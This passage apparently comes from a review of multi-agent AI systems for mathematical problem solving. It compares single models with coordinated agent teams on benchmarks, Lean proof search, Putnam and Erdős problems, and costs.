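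Other results also suggest that the choice of model matters. GPT-5.6 Pro alone did better on TCS-Bench than Colosseum did with either Gemini model. Changing the model made the difference for Google's operating system, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to build. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which an openly available model searches for Lean proofs. On a large collection of Putnam problems, the service matches the lowest reported cost among systems that solve at least 99 percent, and most of the others cost 21 to 440 times as much. Searching with the model takes 86 percent of the running time, and checking in Lean takes 9 percent.

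*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that anyone who wants to serve users with a team instead of a single agent should have to show that the team is worth it. This applies less directly to /teamwork, which mostly runs unattended, but the principle seems right for mathematics too, because a team is harder to build and its failures are harder to trace.

Putnam problems no longer need a team, and in time the nine Erdős problems may not even need repeated attempts. But as models improve, mathematicians will move on to problems that a single agent again solves only rarely, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that teams help most on such problems. The other 344 Erdős problems, which the full version failed to solve, would be a good place to look for this advantage.

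For now, someone with a limited budget should probably start with a few independent agents and pay for a coordinated team only if those agents get stuck. This would have been cheaper on most of the nine Erdős problems, and nobody could have known beforehand that problems 125 and 138 would be the exceptions.
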